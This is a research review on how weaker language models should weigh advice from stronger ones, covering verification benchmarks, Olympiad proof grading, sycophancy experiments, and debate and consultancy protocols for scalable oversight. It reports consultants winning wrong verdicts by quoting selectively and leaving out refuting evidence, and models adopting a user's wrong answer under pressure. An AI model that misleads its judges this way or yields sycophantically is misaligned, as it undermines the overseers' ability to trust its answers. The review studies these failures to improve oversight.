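This was one of 74 scenarios in which the model could test either of two partners before the work began and was told that one of them might later be replaced. Testing a partner was best in 42 of them, and skipping the test was best in the other 32.

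| Model | Unnecessary tests bought, of 32 | Of these, tests with no benefit | Useful tests skipped, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 18 | 2 |

Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 could not have reduced later costs. In all but one of the 108, the models tested the partner that would not be replaced. They may have done so because information about that partner stays valid, but the information was worth less than the price of the test.

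Gemini and Sonnet rarely skipped a useful test, but they also bought most of the useless ones, so they hardly told them apart. Haiku often made both errors, buying 21 tests it didn't need and skipping 8 that were worth buying.

### Learning from ordinary work

A model can also learn about a partner by giving it work. In 15 scenarios, the best first action has a slightly higher immediate cost but produces feedback that improves later decisions. In one of them, the model can reserve the routes recommended by two advisers or rely on just one adviser. Reserving both routes has a lower immediate cost (1.837 compared with 1.860) but reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, and reduces the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681.

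GPT-5.6 Sol chose the more informative action in all 15 scenarios, Luna and Gemini in 12, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. Seven of the 15 had a counterpart in which the first job gave no immediate feedback and the best action was to pay 0.4 for an audit. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times, but it never chose the more informative action in the seven original versions, where it could have learned from the work itself. Counting paid checks, as Chen did, would therefore not fully measure how well a model learns about its partners.

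*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li et al., 2026) reports a related weakness in three older models, including GPT-5. Each model delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers that were right 60 and 50 percent of the time. The prompt showed each peer's record so far. The models often settled on one peer within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one. This meant at most five fewer correct answers per run on average, but it also kept the models from gathering the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

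### Misdirected help and supplied probabilities

In another 74 scenarios, the model could pay to improve one of two partners. In one, an assembly task depends on timing, which one partner gets right 69 percent of the time, and on making parts compatible, which the other gets right 55 percent of the time. Helping either partner costs 0.6. Help would raise the first partner's success rate by about 16 percentage points and the second's by 22.5. Chu and Huang's calculation still favours helping with timing, which matters more in the later jobs, and gives an expected total of 12.39 compared with 14.31. Sonnet helped the other partner. Across these scenarios, eight of Sonnet's nine errors were helping the wrong partner, and Haiku made the same mistake ten times.

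These errors could come from estimating the partner's reliability poorly or from using a good estimate badly. On 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang therefore gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the rules and the feedback so far. They compared decisions made with and without the probabilities after identical histories. Among the 396 comparisons where both answers were readable, 18 decisions improved and 10 got worse. Haiku corrected six errors and made five new ones. Qwen completed 20 scenarios without an error, up from 12, but only two of its decisions improved in these comparisons, so most of its gain seems to have come from giving readable answers more often.

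Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since each condition had only one run. Still, the small net gain suggests that estimating reliability was not the main difficulty. You et al. got a much larger improvement in their numerical task by giving the models the expected score of each action, so that they only had to compare the scores. Chu and Huang did not try this, but they suggest it as a next step.

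### From stipulated partners to real answers

The benchmark tests decisions about reliability more directly than it tests deference to a stronger model. Its partners need not be more capable than the model, and each is a set of probabilities, with no reasoning or answer for the model to assess. In many scenarios the model has no competing answer either, so its confidence in its own judgement doesn't affect the decision. The prompt also gives the partner's starting reliability and how it may change, so the model doesn't have to judge whether an old record applies to a new kind of question. A weaker model that receives a real answer it cannot check doesn't have this information, and it may never learn whether the answer was right. It is also unclear whether anyone could compute an optimal policy to compare the model with when there is no answer key.

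Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, used track records with real answers from other models. Their program estimates how likely each adviser is to be right on questions similar to the current one, then decides whether the model should read any advice. Let *T* be the estimated reliability of the best adviser, *κ* the model's chance of being right alone, *ρ* its chance with reliable advice, and *δ* the amount by which unreliable advice lowers its accuracy. The model should consult when

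T(ρ − κ) ≥ (1 − T)δ.

If the model is right 65 percent of the time alone, 90 percent with reliable advice, and 50 percent with bad advice, it should consult once *T* reaches 0.375.

On a set of harder questions, Qwen3-14B scored 66.5 percent without advice. When it read advice from other models on every question, it scored 69.8 percent, but only 50.6 percent when the researchers replaced the advice with wrong answers. With the program, it scored 76.1 percent with the original advice and 68.6 percent with the wrong answers, and the share of questions on which it consulted the other models fell from 90 to 21 percent. The program needs only occasional feedback, but it learns solely from verified answers, so it could not have detected the bad advice on questions whose answers nobody can check.

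## Checking answers to problems the checker cannot solve

A weaker model with no record of its adviser's accuracy can still read the adviser's solution and look for mistakes. This sometimes works even when the model could not have found the solution itself. For instance, a model that cannot factor a large number can easily check proposed factors by multiplying them. A language model's check of a long solution is much less certain than multiplication, so the model has to decide how much to trust it.

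*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such checks work. It tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each as both solver and checker. The models worked on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions on academic subjects and 901 problems that require reasoning about short texts. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem. The checkers judged eight of each solver's solutions to a problem, four right and four wrong where possible. A checker saw the problem and the full solution, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

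A checker's *true positive rate* is the share of right answers it accepts, and its *true negative rate* is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Neither means much alone, because a checker that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100 percent and a true negative rate of zero. The average of the two, called *balanced accuracy*, is 50 percent for that checker and also for one that guesses at random.

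### Errors by stronger models

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers showed a similar decline in all three subjects. They accepted most correct answers from any solver, and slightly more when the solver was strong.

Stronger solvers tend to fail on harder problems, which might have explained why their errors were harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared solvers only on problems that every solver had gotten wrong at least once. The prompt also described the solver only as an AI assistant, so the checkers were not responding to reputation, as models do when a label identifies an expert. Something in the solutions themselves made the errors harder to detect.

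One problem suggests why a checker might catch a weaker model's error but miss a stronger model's. It asks for the probability that two people get an even sum if each picks a number at random from the first six primes. Of the 36 possible pairs, 25 have two odd numbers and one has two 2s, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then included the pairs with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction, rejected the solution and calculated 13/18. GPT-4o omitted the pair of 2s at the start, did everything else correctly and got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer, although it had solved the same problem when checking the weaker model.

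When a strong model makes a mistake, it is more often an early oversight carried through an otherwise consistent solution, so a checker looking for contradictions or bad arithmetic finds none. In a larger test, GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, elementary mathematical errors and missing final answers. These flaws were less common in wrong solutions from more capable models. The trend is only a correlation and relies on a language model's labels, but it supports this explanation of why strong models' mistakes are harder to detect.

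The decline in error detection persisted when Qwen2.5-72B had to solve each problem before judging the solution, and when it had to grade the solution step by step. It also appeared in a 235-billion-parameter checker and in two reasoning models.

### How much solving ability helps

On average across all problems, better solvers were better checkers, but the benefit depended on how hard the problem was. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. The table compares pairs of checkers on mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty. Its figures are approximate.

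| Average success rate of all models | How often the two checkers solve such problems | Their balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 40% and 60% | 70% for both |
| 40–50% | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% | Nearly always, for both | 10 points apart |

On hard problems, checkers with more solving ability were hardly better at checking. The researchers suggest that even the best checkers were not good enough at these problems for the extra ability to matter. On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with solving ability. On the easiest problems, checkers that could solve nearly everything still differed in how well they checked, perhaps because some were better at noticing subtle mistakes. A checker that can solve a problem may therefore still miss an error in someone else's answer, as the example with the primes also suggests.

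Harder problems mainly lowered the true positive rate, the share of correct answers that checkers accepted. The share of wrong answers they rejected followed no consistent pattern with difficulty, except that the two reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems. Checkers seem to reject more correct answers on hard problems because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained an error in its own solution attempt.

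This method can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It will reject every right answer, because none matches its own, and it will reject only about half of the wrong answers, because the rest match its choice. Its balanced accuracy is then about 25 percent. Zhou and colleagues offer this explanation for scores below 50 percent on the hardest text problems, some of which had three options. With ten options, wrong answers rarely match the checker's choice, and the same calculation gives about 44 percent.

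If a checker objects only because it got a different answer, its objection is not a separate check. The rule for two conflicting answers already covers this case, so the weaker model should not count the objection as further evidence against the stronger model.

### Judges on questions they can and cannot answer

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) split each judge's verdicts by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The 11 judges assessed answers from three models. On the academic questions in MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8 when judging answers to questions it had answered correctly and 32.7 on the rest. The other ten judges also scored higher on questions they had answered correctly, by 32 to 56 points.

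These figures exaggerate the importance of knowing the answer. The score is F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of accepted answers that are right, and it falls when fewer of the answers are right to begin with. That is probably the case on questions the judge fails, because other models probably fail them too. Suppose a judge always accepts 90 percent of right answers and rejects 50 percent of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right, its F1 is 89. If only 20 are right, its F1 is 46, even though it judges just as well.

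The judges' leniency widens the gap. On average, they overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. This does a great deal of harm when most answers are wrong, but little when most are right. Even on MMLU Pro questions they had answered correctly themselves, strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B recognized only about 60 percent of wrong answers as wrong.

Lin and colleagues then measured how strongly a model's success at answering a question correlated with its success at judging an answer to that question, controlling for whether the judged answer was right. On three of their datasets, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never exceeded 0.5. Giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU Pro, the reference improved judging only for models that answered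 more than half of the questions correctly, since a wrong reference leads a judge to reject right answers.

The study deliberately paired relatively strong judges with relatively weak solvers, whereas deference matters when the judge is weaker than the solver. The results are still relevant because if strong judges miss many of the errors that weaker models make, weak judges are unlikely to do better with the errors of stronger ones.

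### Mistakes in Olympiad proofs

The problems so far had short answers, which a checker can sometimes compare with its own, but it cannot check a proof this way. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from mathematical competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, most of them without a short final answer. Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and marked a step wrong if it was unjustified or relied on an earlier mistake. They judged 1,080 of the steps correct.

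The researchers then asked 29 models to grade the same steps. They report the ordinary average and the harmonic mean of each model's true positive and true negative rates, which together determine both rates. The table gives the calculated rates for five models.

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
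| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker checkers accepted almost everything, so their approval of a step was almost no evidence that it was correct. All three models that wrote the proofs caught Claude's mistakes more easily than those of the two stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini both found Gemini's mistakes the hardest to catch.

Many of the accepted errors were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini proved that two expressions were equal for a single input, then concluded that they were equal in general. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, approved the step without mentioning the gap.

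OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did better with more reasoning, as its harmonic mean rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest. Majority votes among 4 to 16 verdicts at the lowest setting did not meaningfully improve the result. The researchers suggest that a checker has to follow a proof in sequence, so it benefits more from reading the proof once carefully than from reading it several times in a hurry.

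Pandit and colleagues also conclude that verifying is easier than solving, so a checker may not need to be as capable as the solver. When the three models that wrote the proofs graded their own work, they usually graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this comparison is a weak test. If 60 percent of a model's steps are correct and it approves every step, it has graded 60 percent correctly without checking anything. Grading a larger share correctly shows only that the model rejects more bad steps than good ones.

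### When to defer over an objection

When a weaker model thinks it has found a mistake in a stronger model's answer, whether it should act on the objection depends on how often its objections are correct. They can be correct surprisingly rarely.

In a hypothetical example, a checker rejects 10 percent of right answers. It examines 100 answers from a strong solver that is right 90 percent of the time and 100 from a weak solver that is right half the time. The strong solver's errors are harder to catch, so the checker rejects only 40 percent of them, compared with 80 percent of the weak solver's.

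| | Strong solver | Weak solver |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 9 of 90 | 5 of 50 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Objections that are correct | 4 of 13 (31%) | 40 of 45 (89%) |
| Accepted answers that are right | 81 of 87 (93%) | 45 of 55 (82%) |

The checker is nearly always correct when it objects to an answer from the weak solver, but when it objects to one from the strong solver, the answer still has a 69 percent chance of being right. The checker's own answer, if it has a different one, can then be right at most 31 percent of the time. A weaker model that wants to answer as many questions correctly as possible should therefore defer to the strong solver even after finding an apparent mistake, unless it has a special reason to be confident in that objection.

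In general, if the solver is right with probability *a*, an objection is more likely correct than not when

TNR / (1 − TPR) > a / (1 − a),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. This has the same form as the condition that Tang and Lin's results implied for reversing an answer. For the strong solver, the left side is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 and the right side is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the objection fails the test.

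Most of the drop from 89 to 31 percent occurs because the strong solver makes few mistakes, so most of the answers the checker could reject are right. If the checker had caught 80 percent of the strong solver's mistakes too, it would have made 8 correct objections and 9 incorrect ones, and only 47 percent of its objections would have been correct. The rest of the drop, from 47 to 31 percent, occurs because the strong solver's errors are subtler and the checker catches a smaller share of them.

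The condition is hard to meet at the rates that Zhou and colleagues measured. Qwen2.5-72B caught 17 percent of Qwen3-32B's errors. If a checker with that catch rate judged a solver with 90 percent accuracy, it would have to reject fewer than 2 percent of right answers for most of its objections to be correct. Finding out whether a checker meets this standard requires someone to grade a sample of the answers it judged.

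An objection too weak to overturn an answer may still be a reason to ask for another answer. In the example, 90 percent of the strong solver's answers are right, but among the answers the checker accepts, 93 percent are right. If the solver could try again after each objection, and its attempts were independent, its accuracy would rise to 93 percent. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar filter by discarding the solutions that GPT-4o rejected and measuring how many of the rest were right. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70 to 80 percent of the time, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and 2.5 points after. The strongest solvers gained much less, because GPT-4o missed most of their errors. Repeated attempts also can't help if a solver makes the same mistake every time.

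### The number of clues needed to refute an answer

A checker can reject an answer without knowing the right one if it can find a contradiction. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* measures how hard that is. Its logic puzzles describe a row of houses, each with attributes such as an owner's nationality and a pet. A list of clues determines who owns what. The measure, written min_k, is the smallest number of clues that together make a proposed answer impossible. If C is the full set of clues and *a* the proposed answer,

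min_k(a) = the size of the smallest set S within C such that S and *a* contradict each other.

In one small puzzle with five clues, a clue states that the Swede has the colour white. That clue alone refutes the claim that the Swede has red, so the claim's min_k, the smallest number of clues needed to refute it, is 1. The claim that the Dane owns a dog is also false, but refuting it takes at least four clues, so its min_k is 4. In larger puzzles, the most demanding claims require 16. A program verified each count by finding a set of that many clues that refutes the claim and confirming that no smaller set does.

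Eight models answered each question without using their reasoning modes. A user then pushed the same wrong answer three times. The models had adopted it by the end of 6.4 percent of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and 48.0 percent when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. Many of the replies that rejected the user's answer quoted the clue it contradicted.

The puzzles with higher counts were also larger, with up to seven houses and 33 clues, so size might explain part of the increase. To control for this, each puzzle came with two questions. A single clue was enough to refute the wrong answer to the easier question, while refuting the wrong answer to the harder one took several. All eight models deferred more often on the harder question, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points. However, a single clue also gave the correct answer to the easier question, so the comparison doesn't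 separate the difficulty of refuting an answer from the difficulty of finding one.

Systems of linear equations help separate the ability to solve a problem from the ability to check an answer. Solving eight equations with eight unknowns is laborious, but substituting the proposed values into one equation usually reveals a mistake. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems and 24.4 percent of the harder puzzle questions. It still gave way less often on the equations, adopting the user's wrong answer at some point in 27.6 percent of conversations, compared with 59.8 percent for the harder puzzle questions. It held the wrong answer in its final reply in 1.2 percent of conversations about equations and 12.5 percent of those about the harder puzzle questions. The two kinds of problem differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a model can resist a wrong answer to a problem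 it can't solve if the answer is easy to refute.

A stronger model's mistakes may rarely be that easy to refute. A capable solver has probably already caught the errors that one clue or one substitution would reveal, so the remaining errors probably take many steps to expose. The puzzle experiment can't confirm this, because a program, not a stronger model, chose the wrong answers used in it.

### Giving way without a check

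As described earlier, models gave way in 3.5 percent of conversations about solvable puzzles and 35.5 percent of those about unsolvable ones. This gap depends on how the study decided which puzzles a model could solve. To classify a puzzle for each model, the researchers used the model's first answers, before any pressure, in the other 12 conversations about the same puzzle. They counted the puzzle as solvable if at least 80 percent of these answers were correct and as unsolvable if at most 20 percent were.

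Both figures are probably too low, because they count only the model's last reply. Some models adopted the user's answer and later withdrew it, as the two sets of figures for Luna show. On questions with a known answer, only 23 percent of withdrawals restored it, and the rest led to a different answer or to none.

The experiment can't show when deference helps, because the adviser was a user whose answer was always wrong. But the models' own answers to the unsolvable puzzles were right at most 20 percent of the time, so they would have scored higher by adopting the answers of any adviser who was right more often than that.

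The two models that never gave way at maximum reasoning could solve almost every puzzle at that setting. Claude Sonnet 5 went from solving 69.9 percent of the harder puzzle questions to all of those it finished, and Luna went from 24.4 to 98.1 percent. Sonnet exceeded its limit of 64,000 tokens on some of the largest puzzles, and the researchers excluded those replies. In the conversations available at both settings, Sonnet's rate of giving way fell by 7.8 percentage points and Luna's by 12.5. At maximum reasoning, the models therefore faced almost no puzzles they could attempt but not solve, so the experiment does not show how they would treat advice on a problem they still could not solve.

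## Weak judges hearing one strong model or two

The checkers in the previous section judged finished solutions alone, and they missed many of the strongest models' errors. In *consultancy*, one strong model argues for an answer, and a weaker judge can also question it before deciding. In *debate*, two strong models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Both formats come from research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. If the judge's verdicts are accurate enough, developers could use them to train the strong model.

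Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure as ordinary use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy is therefore closer to deference than debate is. But researchers usually assign the consultant an answer that is wrong half the time. A judge that always agrees with such a consultant scores 50 percent, as it would with the coin-toss adviser in the latitude task. The consultant's support for an answer is then no evidence for that answer, and only the content of its argument can help the judge.

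The open versions let the strong model choose which answer to defend. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it judges correct. In *open debate*, one debater picks an answer and the other argues for the alternative. A strong model usually picks correctly, so its choice is evidence, and always agreeing with it can be a good policy for the judge.

### Judges who cannot see the text

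In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The strong models, called experts, were copies of GPT-4-Turbo and could read the story, while the judge saw only the question and two possible answers. The experts could also quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Whether the judge heard one expert or two, the exchange ran for three rounds and had the same word limit. The experts wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model, standing in for the judge, rated most persuasive.

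The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Human | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5 percent, so debate recovered about 60 percent of what the judge lost by not seeing it.

Khan and colleagues examined every wrong verdict by a human judge to find the cause. In 74 percent of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. A consultant with the wrong answer could quote passages that seemed to support it and leave out the one that refuted it. The judge then couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding contrary evidence or there was none. The judge went along with the consultant without any plausible evidence in only 14 percent of these verdicts. In a debate, the other expert has a reason to quote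 the missing passage. Judges reached wrong verdicts in debates most often because the expert with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

The language-model judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did, because greater persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer.

The human judges also stated their confidence, which makes this one of the few debate experiments to measure calibration. They were somewhat underconfident after debates, but better calibrated than after consultancies. Their confidence also helped show which verdicts to trust. They were at least 75 percent confident in their debate verdicts on 65 percent of the questions, and they were right on 94 percent of those. Since they were right on 88 percent overall, they must have been right on about 77 percent of the rest.

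Debate made GPT-4-Turbo a more accurate judge, but language-model judges were overconfident in every format. Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence from its token probabilities and found that even its most confident consultancy verdicts were not very accurate. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet remained more than 98 percent confident.

### When the strong model chooses wrongly

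Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine sets of two-choice questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. When the arguing model was assigned the answer to defend, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task.

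The open versions, in which Gemini chose which answer to defend, are more relevant to deference. It chose correctly on 88 percent of the questions about a hidden article, 84 percent of the text questions where the judge saw everything, and 71 percent of the questions with images. A judge that always agreed with it would have been right equally often. In open consultancy, the judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right, so they accepted most of its errors. Judges in open debate were a little less accurate than those in open consultancy when the first debater had chosen correctly, and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly.

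Some invented figures show what this trade can mean. Suppose the strong model is right on 84 of 100 questions.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices accepted | 76 of 84 | 71 of 84 |
| Wrong choices accepted | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Judge's accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Accepted choices that are right | 84% | 89% |
| Rejected choices that are wrong | 2 of 10 | 7 of 20 |

The consultancy judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. An answer it accepts is 84 percent likely to be right, the same as before it judged. The debate judge does better, but 13 of its 20 objections are still mistaken. Either judge would score higher by accepting every choice, so a weaker model whose only goal is correct answers should still defer. But if the verdicts are used to train the strong model, as Kenton and colleagues had in mind, each accepted error rewards it for being wrong.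 For that purpose, the debate judge's 9 accepted errors are much better than the consultancy judge's 14, even though the two judges are equally accurate.

The real experiment has an important limitation as a test of deference. Kenton and colleagues built the open versions from the conversations with assigned answers, keeping those where the assigned answer was the one Gemini would have chosen. Nothing the judge saw distinguished a chosen answer from an assigned one, so it could not have known that the speaker deserved 84 percent trust instead of 50. A judge that knew this might have deferred more.

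Judges were misled more often by wrong answers that Gemini had chosen than by wrong answers in general. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemini chooses wrongly on harder questions. If so, the judge is less able to reject Gemini's answer on the questions where Gemini is more likely to be wrong.

### Judges who can see all the evidence

When the judge can't read the source, a debate helps by bringing it relevant passages. Kenton and colleagues also tested questions in mathematics, science and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. Debate still gave better results than assigned consultancy, but it was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. Compared with answering alone, GPT-3.5 did significantly better when judging a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was as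 strong as the debaters.

Khan and colleagues got similar results in earlier tests. Claude 2 did no better on general-knowledge questions when it read GPT-4 debating itself. When GPT-4 was both judge and debater, it did worse with debate than without it on nine of ten tests.

One reason may be that judges can fail to recognise a decisive objection even when a debater raises it. Kenton and colleagues read the transcripts of 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong side. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, and often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Asking the judges to reason before answering tended to make them less accurate. The researchers suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the better reasoning in the debate.

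Results for newer judges also vary. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, though a drop of that size could be chance (p = 0.068). The two judges started at nearly the same accuracy, so initial accuracy can't explain why debate helped only one.

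### A proposer and a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps a judge that sees everything. They let both strong speakers hold their own views. A *proposer* solves a problem and defends its solution. The same model, in a separate role as *critic*, decides whether it agrees and argues accordingly. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, where the judge hears only the proposer. This is a fairer comparison than assigned consultancy because the proposer never has to defend an answer it believes is wrong.

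The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. A program could check whether each solution was right. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved alone and the gain from debate over consultancy.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Solved alone, strong model | Solved alone, judge | Gain from debate, points |
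|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, mainly because the consultancy judge did better. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable, so the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points. The two small differences could easily be due to chance.

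The gains are in *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, which gives little credit for blanket approval. The first is the F1 score that Lin and colleagues used. If TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge approves, FP the number of incorrect ones it approves, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The second does the same for incorrect solutions, with approval and rejection exchanged.

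A large gain in macro-F1 can correspond to a much smaller gain in accuracy. For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70 percent. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. Another judge approves 66 of the right solutions and 15 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 81 percent, and its F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.61 give a macro-F1 of 0.74. The second judge leads by 11 points in accuracy and 33 points in macro-F1.

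Debate helped mostly with judging wrong solutions. In the three pairings that gained, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The F1 for incorrect solutions rose by 20.8 to 24.7 points, compared with 4 to 7 for correct ones. Hearing only the proposer had made judges more willing to agree with it, whether or not it was right. The critic gave them specific reasons to reject a solution, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule.

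### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain, the first being that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They measured this *critic–judge gap* as the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the problem and the solution. The critic was clearly better in the pairings that gained. In those that gained nothing, the gap was slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen models.

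The difference in problem-solving ability between the strong model and the judge doesn't predict the results as well. Among the programming pairs, the one that gained had the smallest difference, 8.5 points, and the one with the largest difference gained nothing. All the strong models, including those whose judges gained nothing, were also better at verifying solutions than at producing them. The judge needs a critic that is better than it is at spotting errors.

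The second condition is that the judge must treat the critic's words as claims to check, not as testimony. For example, if a critic objects that a program fails when a list has only one item, the judge can trace the program on such a list. A judge that only weighs the objection against the proposer's assurances is treating it as testimony, which is what deference relies on.

To see which judges did this, the researchers reviewed the judges' written responses on a sample of the programming problems. The table shows how often the judge worked something out for itself in responses that reached the right verdict. "Opening only" means there were no later speeches.

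| Judge | Consultancy, opening only | Consultancy, full | Debate, opening only | Debate, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The first three judges, which gained from debate, nearly always checked, with or without a critic. The other two checked less often without a critic, and much less often with one. They seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking for themselves.

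This looks like over-deference, but it did the judges no measurable harm. With full debate, gpt-oss-20B checked 31 percent of the time instead of 82, yet its macro-F1 did not fall, probably because the critic was about as accurate as the judge, so trusting it made little difference. The two conditions failed together in both of these pairings, so the experiment can't show which failure mattered. In principle, a judge that checked nothing could still gain from a much better critic by copying its verdicts, but none of the five pairings tested that case.

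After hearing the critic, the three successful judges had macro-F1 scores within 3 points of the critic's own. A judge that copied the critic would have done about as well, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the judges verified its objections or trusted it. Their written checks suggest that they verified the objections. However, Batra and colleagues found that models in debates often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning, so some of these checks may justify a decision the judge had already made.

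The judges needed only one critique. They gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time whether they saw the full debate or only the opening statements, and the later speeches had no measurable effect on macro-F1. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate, presumably because that consultant offered another defence instead of a check.

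Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can support a hypothesis but are too few to establish a general law. The puzzles were much harder than the programming tasks, and the pairings that gained were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the pattern. They suggest measuring the critic–judge gap and the judge's checking habits before relying on debate for a new task. Measuring the gap requires solutions whose correctness is already known.

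### Wider gaps in ability

A judge may need the most help when it is far weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated debate as a game between judge and debaters, which the judge wins by picking the right answer. They gave 13 models two Elo ratings, one as judge and one as debater. Elo ratings come from chess and predict results from the difference between two players. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' is D, the judge's chance of winning is

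1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a judge with a lead of 100 points should win 64 percent of the time.

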